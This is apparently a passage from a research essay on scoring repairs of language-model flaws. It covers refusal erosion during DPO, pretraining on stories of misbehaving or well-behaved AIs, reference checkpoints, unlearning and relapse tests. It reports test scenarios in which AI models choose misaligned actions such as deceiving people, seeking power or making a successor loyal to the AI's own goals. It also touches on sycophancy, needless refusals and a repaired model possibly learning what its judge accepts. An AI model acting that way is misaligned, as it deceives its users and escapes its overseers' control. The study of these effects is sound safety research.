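About a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also occurred in the sources of the safety text, so the figures exclude them. A program counted an answer as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared near its start. This method is crude, but WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise refusals by meaning, gave the same result for 97% to 99% of answers.

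Lu and colleagues also ran SFT and DPO on the 49-billion-token checkpoint without extra pretraining. The next table shows average refusal rates. The rates after DPO are calculated from the erosion.

| Last 500 million tokens | Refusal after SFT | Refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 49.8% |
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% |

Someone choosing a reference from the first column would see no reason to prefer one checkpoint over another.

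### Which text protects, and when

The prose about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text did but gave no consistent protection, so more refusals alone don't explain the safety branch's protection. Mathematics and the second kind of web text did not help either. Lu and colleagues suspect that a refusal is harder to erode when the model has also been trained on text about the harm and why an answer is unsafe, though they haven't shown this.

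That explanation does not easily account for the educational text, which protected refusal strongly on XSTest, somewhat on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. After DPO, the educational branch's average refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Someone searching pretraining data for the source of a refusal problem would probably not think to check schoolbook-style texts.

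The order of the texts also mattered. Two further branches were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, 500 million tokens of each, in opposite orders. The branch trained on the safety text last lost 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. The branch trained on it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points, at least about as much as the ordinary web branch. Training on 500 million tokens of web text after the safety text was therefore enough to undo the protection.

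Someone choosing a reference would therefore need the developer to publish both a full list of the model's training data and the order in which it was used, particularly what came at the end of pretraining.

### How alike were the branches after SFT?

After SFT, the web and safety branches differed by about one point on refusal, instruction following and general ability, and the safety branch was never ahead. The match in general ability is weak evidence that the branches are alike, because these small models scored about 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and any two models that guess will score about the same.

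The six branches weren't quite identical in refusal either. None differed significantly from the safety branch, but three runs per branch are too few to detect small differences. A test of all six together gives F = 3.3, slightly above the usual significance threshold of about 3.1. These differences don't explain the erosion, since the web branch started 1.3 points ahead of the safety branch and ended 6.9 points behind.

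Comparing the probabilities of refusing and complying at the SFT stage might have distinguished the two models before DPO. The models always output their most likely token, so a request counts as refused whether the model favoured refusing strongly or only slightly. Yao and colleagues found the same problem with sycophancy, where the strength of a model's preference for its own answer determines how large a push is needed to change it. If the web branch refused by narrower margins, the same push from DPO would overturn more of its refusals. Counting refusals before DPO would miss that difference.

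Some obvious internal measurements did not reveal this difference between the branches. In one run of each branch, DPO changed the weights by the same relative amount, about 0.17% per layer, so a smaller weight change does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The activations also moved by similar amounts. A probe that measured how far activations lay along a "refusal direction" did not clearly separate the branches.

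Some of the divergence may also be chance. The three runs per branch do not measure chance differences that arise during the branch's 500 million tokens, because they repeat only SFT and DPO, starting from the same copy of the branch. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) made a tiny change to a small model's weights at various points in pretraining, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on identical data. After 200 steps, the two copies from one checkpoint were making almost unrelated updates, while the updates of the two copies from another still differed by only 4%. Two branches trained on the same text might therefore end up less similar than expected.

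But Lu and colleagues got the same result from three separately trained branches that ended on safety text. In the main experiment, the safety text was so short that the model read it 2.3 times. A new branch that read it only once lost 24.4 points on average, compared with 32.8 for the web branch in the same rerun. The branch that read safety text after web text also lost less, so chance is unlikely to explain all three results.

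### Other kinds of training and a second model

The same pattern appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced DPO with RL. In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and a program checked the answer. Both branches learned this about equally well: the web branch got 59.4% right and the safety branch 58.7%. In the other task, called Countdown, the model combined given numbers to reach a target, and both branches got about 40% right. Neither reward involved safety, but both branches refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. All figures in the table are average drops in refusal rate, in percentage points.

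| Model and training after SFT | Web branch | Safety branch | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 ± 0.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena users | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 ± 0.4 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 ± 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 ± 3.4 |
| Pythia 1B, DPO on UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 ± 1.5 |

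Pythia is an older family of open models from EleutherAI. Its two branches were less alike after SFT, when the safety branch refused 79.6% of harmful requests and the web branch refused 84.3%. After DPO, the safety branch refused more than the web branch, 69.1% compared with 59.0%. Because the branches already differed after SFT, Lu and colleagues treat Pythia only as supporting evidence.

A branch that loses fewer refusals is not necessarily safer. The safety branch of OLMo 2 also kept more of its refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of requests that look dangerous but are safe or borderline. Its protection there was 13.5 points, compared with 3.1 on AdvBench in the same set of answers. The two branches differed at most weakly in how harmful a classifier rated their answers. So the safety branch remained more cautious in general, and some of the refusals that DPO removed from the web branch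 may have been unnecessary.

The effect also seems limited to refusal. Lu and colleagues tested the branches for sycophancy but drew no conclusion from the results. The ranking depended on whether they scored the written answer or the probability of agreeing, and on whether they used the chat template when measuring that probability.

### How large the last portion has to be

All of these branches come from early in training, when 500 million tokens are about 1% of the text the model has been trained on. Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment from later OLMo 2 checkpoints with the same amount of new text.

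| Tokens before the branch | New text as a share of these | Average protection |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

The first figure is higher than the 8.2 points above because it includes the overlapping BeaverTails prompts. The second has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so its true value could easily be zero. At 4 trillion tokens, the protection had practically disappeared. At the 49-billion-token checkpoint, reducing the amount of new text instead gave a clear effect with 50 million tokens and almost none with 5 million.

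This is an important limit, since most models that people use were trained on trillions of tokens. But developers usually finish pretraining with more than 500 million tokens of special text. Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% of the 5.9 trillion before them, which is a larger share than in the first row. Mid-training mixes many kinds of text, so its effect on later refusal could be weaker, or several effects could partly cancel out. All the models here also have about 1 billion parameters, and nobody has yet run the same test on a large one.

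### Changing what a model reads about AI

In the second experiment, the base models already behaved differently, and the experiment tested how much of that difference would survive post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model more likely to misbehave when it acts as an AI. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training.

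The researchers varied the text about AI in three ways. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove documents about AI and stories about evil machines. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with other documents from the same collection. For another model, they kept the ordinary data and added synthetic documents in which AIs do harmful things, such as deceiving people or seeking power. For a third, they added documents in which AIs face the same temptations and act well. The added documents made up about 1% of the tokens and included news articles, research papers and film plots.

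The test has 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Tice and colleagues wrote their synthetic documents around 2,671 of these questions, with thousands of documents for each. They held out the other 1,503 to test whether the effect would carry over to new situations.

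All the models then received the same SFT and DPO, based on the public data for OLMo 3. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the first group of questions. The last two columns differ in the prompt's opening instruction, which told the model that it was either an AI assistant or a "helpful, honest, and harmless" one.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After SFT and DPO, "AI assistant" | After SFT and DPO, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
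|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving AIs added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% | 9.4% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the first and third base models may have had little preference. The scores of 73.5% and 9.2% are much clearer evidence that the added text influenced the choices.

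Much of the benefit from stories of well-behaved AIs remained after post-training. Before post-training, the model trained on these stories throughout pretraining scored 35.5 points below the ordinary one. Afterwards the gap was 28.6 points (81% of the original) with the "AI assistant" instruction and 24.2 points (68%) with the other instruction. On the questions without matching documents, the ordinary model scored 40% before post-training and 39% after, while the story-trained model scored 6% and 10%, so the effect isn't just memory of the practice material. Removing text about AI had a smaller effect, of which 70% remained with the "AI assistant" instruction and 42% with the other.

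Tice and colleagues also tried 880 million tokens of classic fiction with a kindly AI added to the plot, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, but this worked much less well than documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. They suggest that much of the text in stories goes to scenery and plot, and that a small model may struggle to apply lessons from gentle settings to dangerous ones.

### When the worse base model becomes the better assistant

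The model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining made misaligned choices more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but much less often afterward. On the questions without matching documents, the two base models had similar rates of misaligned choices, 39.6% for the ordinary model and 40.1% for the other. The same SFT and DPO then lowered the ordinary model's rate by less than a point, to 38.8%, and the other's by 21 points, to 19.1%.

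Lu and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller models and with a different behaviour. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. The safety text in Lu and colleagues' experiment also included unsafe drafts, so a similar mechanism might be at work there.

The effects of order fit that account less well. Safety text protected refusal only when it came last. Documents about misbehaving AIs lowered the final rate when they ran throughout pretraining, but raised it when they came at the end. This may be because the safety text criticised the bad answers, while the other documents presented the harmful choice with the AI's reasons for making it.

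Chance is also a more serious possibility here. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, at about $35,000 per model. The ordinary model came from an earlier project, and the models with added documents read their data in a different order. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to pick an option because of its position. The model given documents about misbehaving AIs throughout training became more aligned early in mid-training, which the researchers could not explain. The difference between 38.8% and 19.1% is large, but it needs to be replicated.

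The synthetic documents added at the end also provide evidence about dose. They filled half of a final billion tokens, or only about 0.1% of everything the model had read. At nearly the same share, Lu and colleagues found a clear effect on refusal in branches from the 49-billion-token checkpoint, but only an uncertain one at 504 billion tokens, which is closer to what these models had read. Here the documents about well-behaved AIs brought the finished assistant from 41.0% down to 14.4%. The two experiments differ in several ways, including a learning rate three times as high in the second, but they suggest that a tiny share of text can matter even late in pretraining if it deals directly with the behaviour in question. The fading effect on refusal may therefore not be a general rule.

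### Flaws with two causes

A developer who added documents about well-behaved AIs at the end of pretraining would see misaligned choices rise from 0.9% to 14.4% during post-training, and would probably blame the post-training data. A developer who applied the same SFT and DPO to the ordinary model would see a high rate in the base model and a slight fall afterwards, and would blame pretraining. Part of each change may come from the test, because base models and assistants answered in slightly different formats, but that can't explain why the rate rose in one case and fell in the other.

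The refusal experiment combines two windows of pretraining text with two stages of post-training. Replacing the web text with safety text lowered average refusal by 1.3 points when measured before DPO and raised it by 6.9 points when measured after. The difference between these two effects, 8.2 points, is the protection in the first table. It is a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the pretraining text depends on the stage of post-training.

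The effects of DPO and the training text interact, so the blame can't be divided fairly between them. The web branch refuses 57.3% of harmful requests after DPO. Skipping DPO would raise that by 32.2 points, and switching to safety text while keeping DPO would raise it by 6.9. Doing both would raise it by only 30.9 points, less than skipping DPO alone. Crediting each cause with the gain from removing it would give shares of 104% and 22% of that 30.9-point gain.

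The clean counterfactual then also depends on which cause one imagines removing. If a repair raised the web branch from 57.3% to 64.2%, its recovery fraction would be 1 with the safety branch after the same DPO as the reference, but (64.2 − 57.3) / (89.5 − 57.3) = 0.21 with the web branch's own SFT checkpoint. Both references are legitimate. The safety branch shows what better pretraining text would have achieved with this DPO, and the SFT checkpoint shows what the model was like before DPO.

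Removing one of several causes may also leave most of the flaw in place. The model trained on little text about AI is close to the clean counterfactual for a flaw caused by such text, yet as a finished assistant it still chose the misaligned action 31.4% of the time. Suppose a repair lowered the ordinary assistant's rate from 41.0% to 35%. With the filtered assistant as the reference, the recovery fraction would be 6 / (41.0 − 31.4) = 0.63. With the ordinary base model, an earlier checkpoint that anyone could have saved, it would be 6 / (41.0 − 44.7) = −1.6, because that checkpoint's misaligned rate was higher than the assistant's before the repair.

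Sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B also seems to have joint causes. The model became much more sycophantic during mid-training, but Huang and Cai found that the questions on which it gives in were still changing. Across the pretraining of OLMo, Apertus and SmolLM3, even neighbouring checkpoints predicted each other's patterns poorly, typically scoring between 0.01 and 0.13, where 1 is perfect prediction. SFT then set most of the final pattern for the Think version, with a score of 0.89, and about half of it for Instruct. Pretraining therefore supplied much of the tendency, while post-training determined which questions would trigger it.

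### Does a disposition matter if it never shows?

One could reply that none of this should affect a repair score. People use the repaired model without training it further, so a weakness that only further training would expose does them no harm. On this view, a reference only has to provide the right target behaviour, whatever else its weights contain.

If nobody will train the model again, the erosion result supports the reply. Suppose a repair raised the web branch's refusal rate after DPO from 57.3% to 75%. The recovery fraction would be 0.55 with the web branch's SFT checkpoint as reference and 0.57 with the safety branch's. The choice of checkpoint barely changes the fraction, even though the two respond very differently to DPO.

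The reply fails when training continues. Suppose two repairs both restore refusal to its level after SFT, so each scores about 1. If another round of DPO then affects one repaired model as DPO affected the web branch, and the other as it affected the safety branch, they will refuse about 57% and 64% of harmful requests, respectively. On the same scale, the first repair will have lost everything it gained and the second will have kept about a fifth. The further training doesn't need to involve safety, since practice at finding common divisors removed 16.9 points from the web branch.

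Further training is common. Companies fine-tune open models for their own purposes, and developers build new versions on old ones. OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its behaviour in safety tests, but still planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Many repairs involve further training. In the OLMo 2 repairs, the SFT checkpoint was both the reference and the starting point for the new DPO run, so the repaired model started with any weakness that checkpoint had inherited from pretraining. The new data might keep the weakness from showing, but a good score against the SFT checkpoint would not prove it was gone.

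A more direct check is to train the reference and the repaired model a little further, in the same way, and compare the erosion in each. The comparison is necessary because every branch in Lu and colleagues' experiment lost some refusal, so a loss alone would not show that a checkpoint is unusual.

The extra training should resemble the training the model will go through, because resistance to one kind doesn't guarantee resistance to another. Tice and colleagues found that the benefits of pretraining on text about well-behaved AIs persisted through further harmless training. But that pretraining gave no protection when they fine-tuned their models on narrowly harmful data, the kind that causes emergent misalignment.

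## Scoring a repair with several imperfect references

The reference models in the cases so far fell short of a clean model in different ways:

| Flaw | Reference | Was the flaw absent from it? | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted false facts and misbehaviour | Checkpoint just before the fine-tuning | Yes, or very nearly | Little |
| Harmful answers after a formatting instruction (OLMo 2 7B) | SFT checkpoint | Nearly, in ordinary tests | Mathematics, needless refusals, formatting |
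| Giving up correct answers (OLMo 3 7B) | SFT checkpoint | No | All the other effects of DPO and RL |
| Evaluation awareness (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Early post-training checkpoint | Probably not, though it mentioned tests less | Formatting habits, slightly worse behaviour |
| None known (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite preview) | Stable version | Unknown | Tables, headings, mathematical notation |
| Faults of chat models in general | Base model | Depends on the fault | Chat template, assistant role, confidence |
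| Loss of refusals during DPO (OLMo 2 1B) | SFT checkpoint | Mostly, but with a hidden weakness | All the other effects of DPO |

Several designs reduce the errors these shortcomings cause, but each requires something extra, such as another training run or a second model family.

### A sibling run without the suspected cause

When researchers suspect that particular data caused a flaw, the best reference they can make is a sibling run trained without that data. The sibling goes through the same training stages as the flawed model, so the two should have similar abilities and style.

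Machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model, uses a retrained model as its standard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, define success roughly as

distance( models after unlearning, models retrained without S ) ≤ τ

Here S is the data the model should forget, and τ is the largest acceptable difference. Each side stands for a distribution of models, because training with a different random seed gives a different model.

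This standard catches repairs that only look successful. A model retrained without S may still answer some questions about S partly correctly. A model that refuses all such questions scores lower, which many benchmarks count as better, but it is further from the retrained model. Similarly, a repair could reduce a flaw rate to zero by making the model refuse, even though the sibling answers normally and has a rate of 5%.

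A sibling also tests whether the researchers suspected the right cause. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) makes this point about models that judge people's engagement from clips of them. Retraining without certain people's clips first shows whether those clips did any harm, and only then whether a fix that takes less compute achieves the same result. If a sibling still has the flaw at nearly the full rate, the recovery fraction is unusable, but the researchers have learned that they removed the wrong data.

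Critics of the retraining standard raise problems that also apply to repairs. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that retraining is often too expensive and directly targets only information observable in the training data. Yoon and colleagues add that many requests to "forget" a behaviour don't correspond to any definite set of data. To remove help with bomb-making, for example, someone has to make a policy decision about whether general chemistry counts too. Yoon and colleagues want researchers to state which guarantee they claim and which reference model they compare against.

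Researchers who searched OLMo 3's preference data found almost no examples that taught sycophancy, so they could not delete the sycophantic part of the data, though they could change who wrote the answers.

Others have tried to evaluate unlearning without a retrained model. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) suggests measuring how similar the unlearned model's representations still are to the original's, but calls a reliable test of this kind an open problem. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes a test for whether a model still depends statistically on the forgotten data. You have to know which data to check to use that test, so it wouldn't help with a flaw of unknown origin.

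Researchers can also replace the suspected data instead of dropping it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The version trained only on correct advice serves as a sibling for the others. Because it also learned to give medical advice, comparing the others with it removes the effect of that learning, while comparing them with the original model would not.

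Even with this reference, the result depended on whether the models ran with reasoning on. With reasoning on, the Qwen model behaved just like its sibling until more than three quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Someone who tested only with reasoning on would have found nothing to repair in most of these models.

### Difference in differences

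Suppose that a flaw rate rises from 12% to 30% in the flawed run. In a sibling run from the same checkpoint, it rises from 12% to 17%. A repair then brings the flawed model down to 20%. The recovery fraction depends on the reference:

against the earlier checkpoint: (30 − 20) / (30 − 12) = 0.56

against the sibling's endpoint: (30 − 20) / (30 − 17) = 0.77

The lower score blames the suspected data for the whole rise of 18 points, but 5 of those points appear without it. A difference in differences subtracts them:

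(30 − 12) − (17 − 12) = 13 points

The repaired model's 20% therefore consists of 12 percentage points present before the run, 5 that the rest of the training added and 3 that remain from the suspected cause. The score of 0.77 fairly describes how well the repair removed that cause, but it would be misleading as a description of the finished model, which still shows the flaw in a fifth of its answers. Even a repair that scored perfectly against the sibling would leave the flaw in 17% of answers.

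Both runs start at 12%, so the starting value cancels out and the 13 points are the gap between 30% and 17%. Subtracting the starting values affects the result only when they differ, as they did for the protection measure in the refusal experiment, where the branches began DPO with slightly different refusal rates.

Starting points can also differ when nobody can rerun the training and researchers borrow a comparison from a similar model. Suppose the same training stage, without the suspected data, raised another model's flaw rate from 8% to 13%. If the flawed model, which started at 12%, would also have gained 5 points, its clean endpoint is 17%, as before. But if training multiplies the odds of a faulty answer instead of adding a fixed number of points, the borrowed model's factor of 1.7 would take 12% to 19%. The recovery fraction would then be (30 − 20) / (30 − 19) = 0.91 instead of 0.77.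 Two rates from a borrowed model aren't enough to determine which assumption is right.

The borrowed comparison is also noisier because it combines four measured rates instead of two. With 500 answers per model, the standard error of the 13-point effect is about 2.6 points with a true sibling and 3.2 points with a borrowed one.

Comparing differences has a further advantage when another model judges the answers. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out if they are the same before and after a change. This holds exactly for the recovery fraction. Suppose the judge misses a share m of faulty answers and wrongly flags a share e of good ones. A true rate x then appears as

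measured rate = e + (1 − m − e) x

The added e disappears from every difference, and the factor (1 − m − e) cancels in the ratio. In the first section's example, a judge that wrongly flagged good answers made it unclear which target was right. A real reference model avoids that problem because the judge makes the same mistakes on it. But this only works if the judge's error rates are the same for all three models. If the judge tends to flag long answers and the reference writes short ones, the errors won't cancel.

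### A threshold for ordinary drift

Nearly any further training changes a model's behaviour a little. To avoid counting such changes as new flaws, researchers can first measure how much harmless training changes the same model. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, needed such a rule to predict which datasets would make a model misbehave. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and used multiple-choice questions to test them for 16 kinds of misbehaviour.

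In their rule, a behaviour counts as new only if it passes two tests. The increase must be statistically significant over the 200 questions for that behaviour. This alone would be too lenient, since with so many questions an increase of half a percentage point can be significant. The increase must therefore also exceed

threshold = μ + K σ

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on six harmless question-and-answer datasets, on subjects such as astronomy, law and music theory. For each behaviour, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change across these six runs. To choose K for each model, they repeatedly calculated the threshold from three of the runs, checked it on the other three, and took the smallest K that gave false alarms in at most 5% of cases on average.

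In an invented example, six harmless runs raise a flaw rate by 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 points. The average is 1.5 points and the standard deviation is about 1.05. With K = 2, the threshold is therefore 3.6 points. A rise from 12% to 15% would count as ordinary drift, but a rise from 12% to 30% would not.

The sibling's 5-point rise in the earlier example would also exceed this threshold, even though the sibling never saw the suspected data. Drift in the harmless runs is comparable only if those runs resemble the real training in length and kind. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 examples per dataset, which suits short fine-tuning but would set too low a threshold for a full stage of post-training.

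The method also assumes that the harmless data really is harmless. If every ordinary dataset makes a model somewhat more sycophantic, the average μ includes that increase and the rule counts it as normal. *Alignment Forecasting* gives some reason for concern. When the researchers removed suspicious rows from UltraChat, an ordinary set of chat examples, the models trained on the rest usually chose fewer bad answers in the multiple-choice test. The benefit was unclear in simulated conversations.

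The same idea can provide a placebo for a repair. If the repair is fine-tuning, researchers can also fine-tune the flawed model on harmless data for just as long. Suppose this alone lowers the flaw rate from 30% to 27%. The placebo then closes 3 of the 13 points between the flawed model and the sibling, or 0.23 of the gap, so the targeted part of the repair accounts for only 7 of the 10 points by which the flaw rate fell after the repair. For OLMo 2, random switching served as the placebo and lowered the harm rate by about a third.

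Six extra training runs per model are feasible when fine-tuning is short, although Chen and colleagues say their forecasts are meant to avoid spending compute this way. A check that takes much less compute is to sample the same model twice and confirm that the difference is close to zero. Kaplan does this, and the test of the delta-crosscoder on identical copies was similar. This kind of check reveals noise from sampling and judging but not the drift that training causes.

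### Two or more references, reported as a range

Different references can disagree even about whether a model got better or worse. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured how often checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B gave unsafe answers to two collections of harmful requests:

| Checkpoint | AILuminate | SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.4% | 39.0% |
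| Instruct, after SFT | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Instruct, final | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| Think, after SFT | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| Think, final | 15.3% | 7.6% |

On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gives unsafe responses much less often than the base model but about twice as often as the SFT checkpoint. If a repair lowered the Instruct model's rate to 6.8%, the recovery fraction would be 0.60 against the SFT checkpoint and −0.12 against the base model. Reporting a range of "−0.12 to 0.60" would not be useful, because the base model has more of the flaw than the model under repair. A range should include only references that clearly have less of the flaw.

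Whether a checkpoint qualifies can depend on the test. Think's SFT checkpoint is slightly safer than the final model on AILuminate but less safe on SORRY-Bench. For Instruct on SORRY-Bench, the gap is only 0.9 points, so a small error in either rate would greatly change the fraction.

Latif and colleagues also carried out a repair that shows how wide such a range can be. They worked on VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that is less safe than Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was trained from. At each step, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores the copies' answers, and moves the weights towards the copies that did well. A penalty keeps the weights near their starting values. The training used only 30 prompts, half of them harmful, and included a safety instruction that the researchers left out of the final test.

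The table gives the unsafe rates and the recovery fractions calculated from them. "Complete response" includes the written-out reasoning.

| What the judge read | VibeThinker | Repaired | Qwen2.5-3B | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response, both collections | 15.4% | 9.9% | 10.5% | 1.12 |
| Complete response, AILuminate | 8.3% | 4.6% | 5.5% | 1.32 |
| Complete response, SORRY-Bench | 22.6% | 15.3% | 14.6% | 0.91 |
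| Final answer only, both collections | 16.6% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 1.44 |

The two separate rates for Qwen2.5-3B average 10.1%, slightly below the published overall figure. Using that average would lower the first fraction to about 1.0. The 95% interval for the overall improvement is 3.5 to 7.6 points, which corresponds to a recovery of about 0.7 to 1.6, even assuming no error in the gap between the two original models.

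The repair seems to have restored roughly the safety of the earlier model, but that model was unsafe in about one response in ten. Against a target of no unsafe responses, the same repair scores only 5.5 / 15.4 = 0.36. Reporting both scores, 0.36 against zero and about 1.1 against the earlier model, is more informative than reporting either alone.

The results also call for caution because Latif and colleagues trained one model per method and looked at the test prompts during earlier exploratory runs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers in both training and the main test, so the repaired model may partly have learned what that judge accepts.

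Written-out reasoning may also explain some of the gap between VibeThinker and its starting model. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, which changes no weights, and found that reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers at all four sizes. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Reasoning had the opposite effect in Kaplan's experiment, where it hid the results of harmful training. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different faults, but both show that turning reasoning on or off can look like a change in the model itself.

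Training the same sibling several times gives another kind of range, which shows how much the results vary by chance. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, retrained image classifiers ten times without one class of images, using a different random seed each time. They then checked whether models that had "unlearned" the class fell within the variation among the ten retrained models.

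Most of the unlearned models looked successful from their outputs. One method, SCRUB, brought accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept 99% on the others. The researchers also measured how similar a model's representations of forgotten-class images were to those of the retrained models, with 1 meaning identical. SCRUB's model scored 0.52, while another retrained model held back as a check scored 0.80, so the difference is larger than a change of seed would produce. Yong and colleagues draw no conclusion from a model that falls inside the range, since it could still differ in ways the measure misses.

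Retraining ten times is realistic for a small image classifier. For a language model, it might be realistic for a short DPO run but not for pretraining. Neither kind of range helps if all the references share the same flaw. Researchers should choose their references before they see the repaired model's score, so that they can't drop whichever one makes the repair look bad.

### An unrelated model as reference

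A flaw that entered during pretraining may be present in every checkpoint and every sibling. To find it, researchers need to compare the model with one that has a different history. The crosscoder with features reserved for each model, which was used to compare Qwen with Llama, allows such comparisons even between different architectures. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents it as a way to screen new models for behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

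By comparing models, the researchers found several features that control behaviour. Qwen3 8B normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it discussed the massacre when they suppressed a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as protected by copyright. In five repeat runs of the Qwen and Llama comparison, the party alignment feature appeared every time and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared four times.

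DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which is built on Qwen3 8B, also has a party-alignment feature. The researchers found it by comparing the model with GPT-OSS-20B. If they had compared it with Qwen3 8B instead, they would probably have classed the feature as shared, and an auditor looking for differences would have overlooked it.

The tool produces thousands of candidates, only a few of which are likely to matter. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* reports that in tests with artificial data, where the researchers knew which concepts belonged to which model, the new design found more model-specific concepts than an ordinary crosscoder but also produced more false positives. No one knows the right answers for real models, so the paper uses an indirect check. It translates a feature into the other model with a separately trained mapping and tests whether steering with it has the same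 effect. Features from the new design were more often impossible to transfer, which suggests that they are specific to one model.

Finding a feature in a model doesn't prove that the model has a fault. Suppressing the American exceptionalism feature had no notable effect on Llama's answers, so the feature may contribute little to those answers unless someone strengthens it. Anthropic also notes that the method can't show where a feature came from, and the researchers have not yet tried it on frontier models.

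An unrelated model is a poor source for x_C in the recovery fraction. Qwen and Llama differ in so many ways that researchers can infer little from a gap between their flaw rates about what either would be like without the flaw. An unrelated model is mainly useful for deciding what to measure. Once researchers know that Qwen has a censorship feature, they can write questions about censored subjects and score a repair on those.

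Unrelated models can also show how low the rate of unsafe answers can be. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, three commercial models gave unsafe answers to 2.5–4.3% of the AILuminate requests, compared with 10.8–21.8% for small Qwen2.5 and Llama models without reasoning training. A repair that restores one of the small models to its earlier checkpoint may still leave it giving unsafe answers several times as often as a good commercial model.

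### Giving both models the same further training

A repaired model can give the same answers as its reference and still be much closer to having the flaw again. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, in an experiment with a clean reference. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another of the same design on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable, which made the repair look perfect.

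The researchers then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps. The repaired model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model, which had never seen it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only predictions, learned about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had behaved alike beforehand, so the repaired model's speed must come from what remained in its weights from its first training. A similar experiment with arithmetic, using multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same result.

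The same comparison can serve as a relapse test for ordinary flaws, with the repaired model R and the reference C:

excess relapse = (R after − R before) − (C after − C before)

In the running example, suppose further training raises the repaired model's flaw rate from 20% to 27% and the sibling's from 17% to 19%. The excess relapse is 7 − 2 = 5 points. If the flawed model's rate rises from 30% to 31%, the recovery fraction falls from 0.77 to (31 − 27) / (31 − 19) = 0.33.

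Clean models can relapse too. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for classifiers retrained without one of ten classes. A relearning procedure raised their accuracy on the missing class from 0% to between 12% and 54%, with an average of 33%. Classifiers that had unlearned the class through fine-tuning rose to 32% on average, which would look like a serious failure without the retrained models for comparison. With an earlier, weaker relearning procedure, the retrained models regained about 11%, compared with 5% for the fine-tuned ones. The choice of procedure can therefore change how large the difference between two models looks.

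For language models, retraining seems to offer more protection than most unlearning methods. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) took versions of Llama 2 that had unlearned certain facts and trained them on those facts again. The paper's own method resisted relearning better than the other unlearning methods, but less well than retraining.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that even harmless further training tends to bring back content a model has unlearned. *BLUR* (2025) reports that models regained some unlearned biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on general-purpose data, and that more content returns when the new data overlaps with what the model unlearned. A thorough relapse test would therefore use at least one dataset close to the flaw and one that resembles the model's likely future training.

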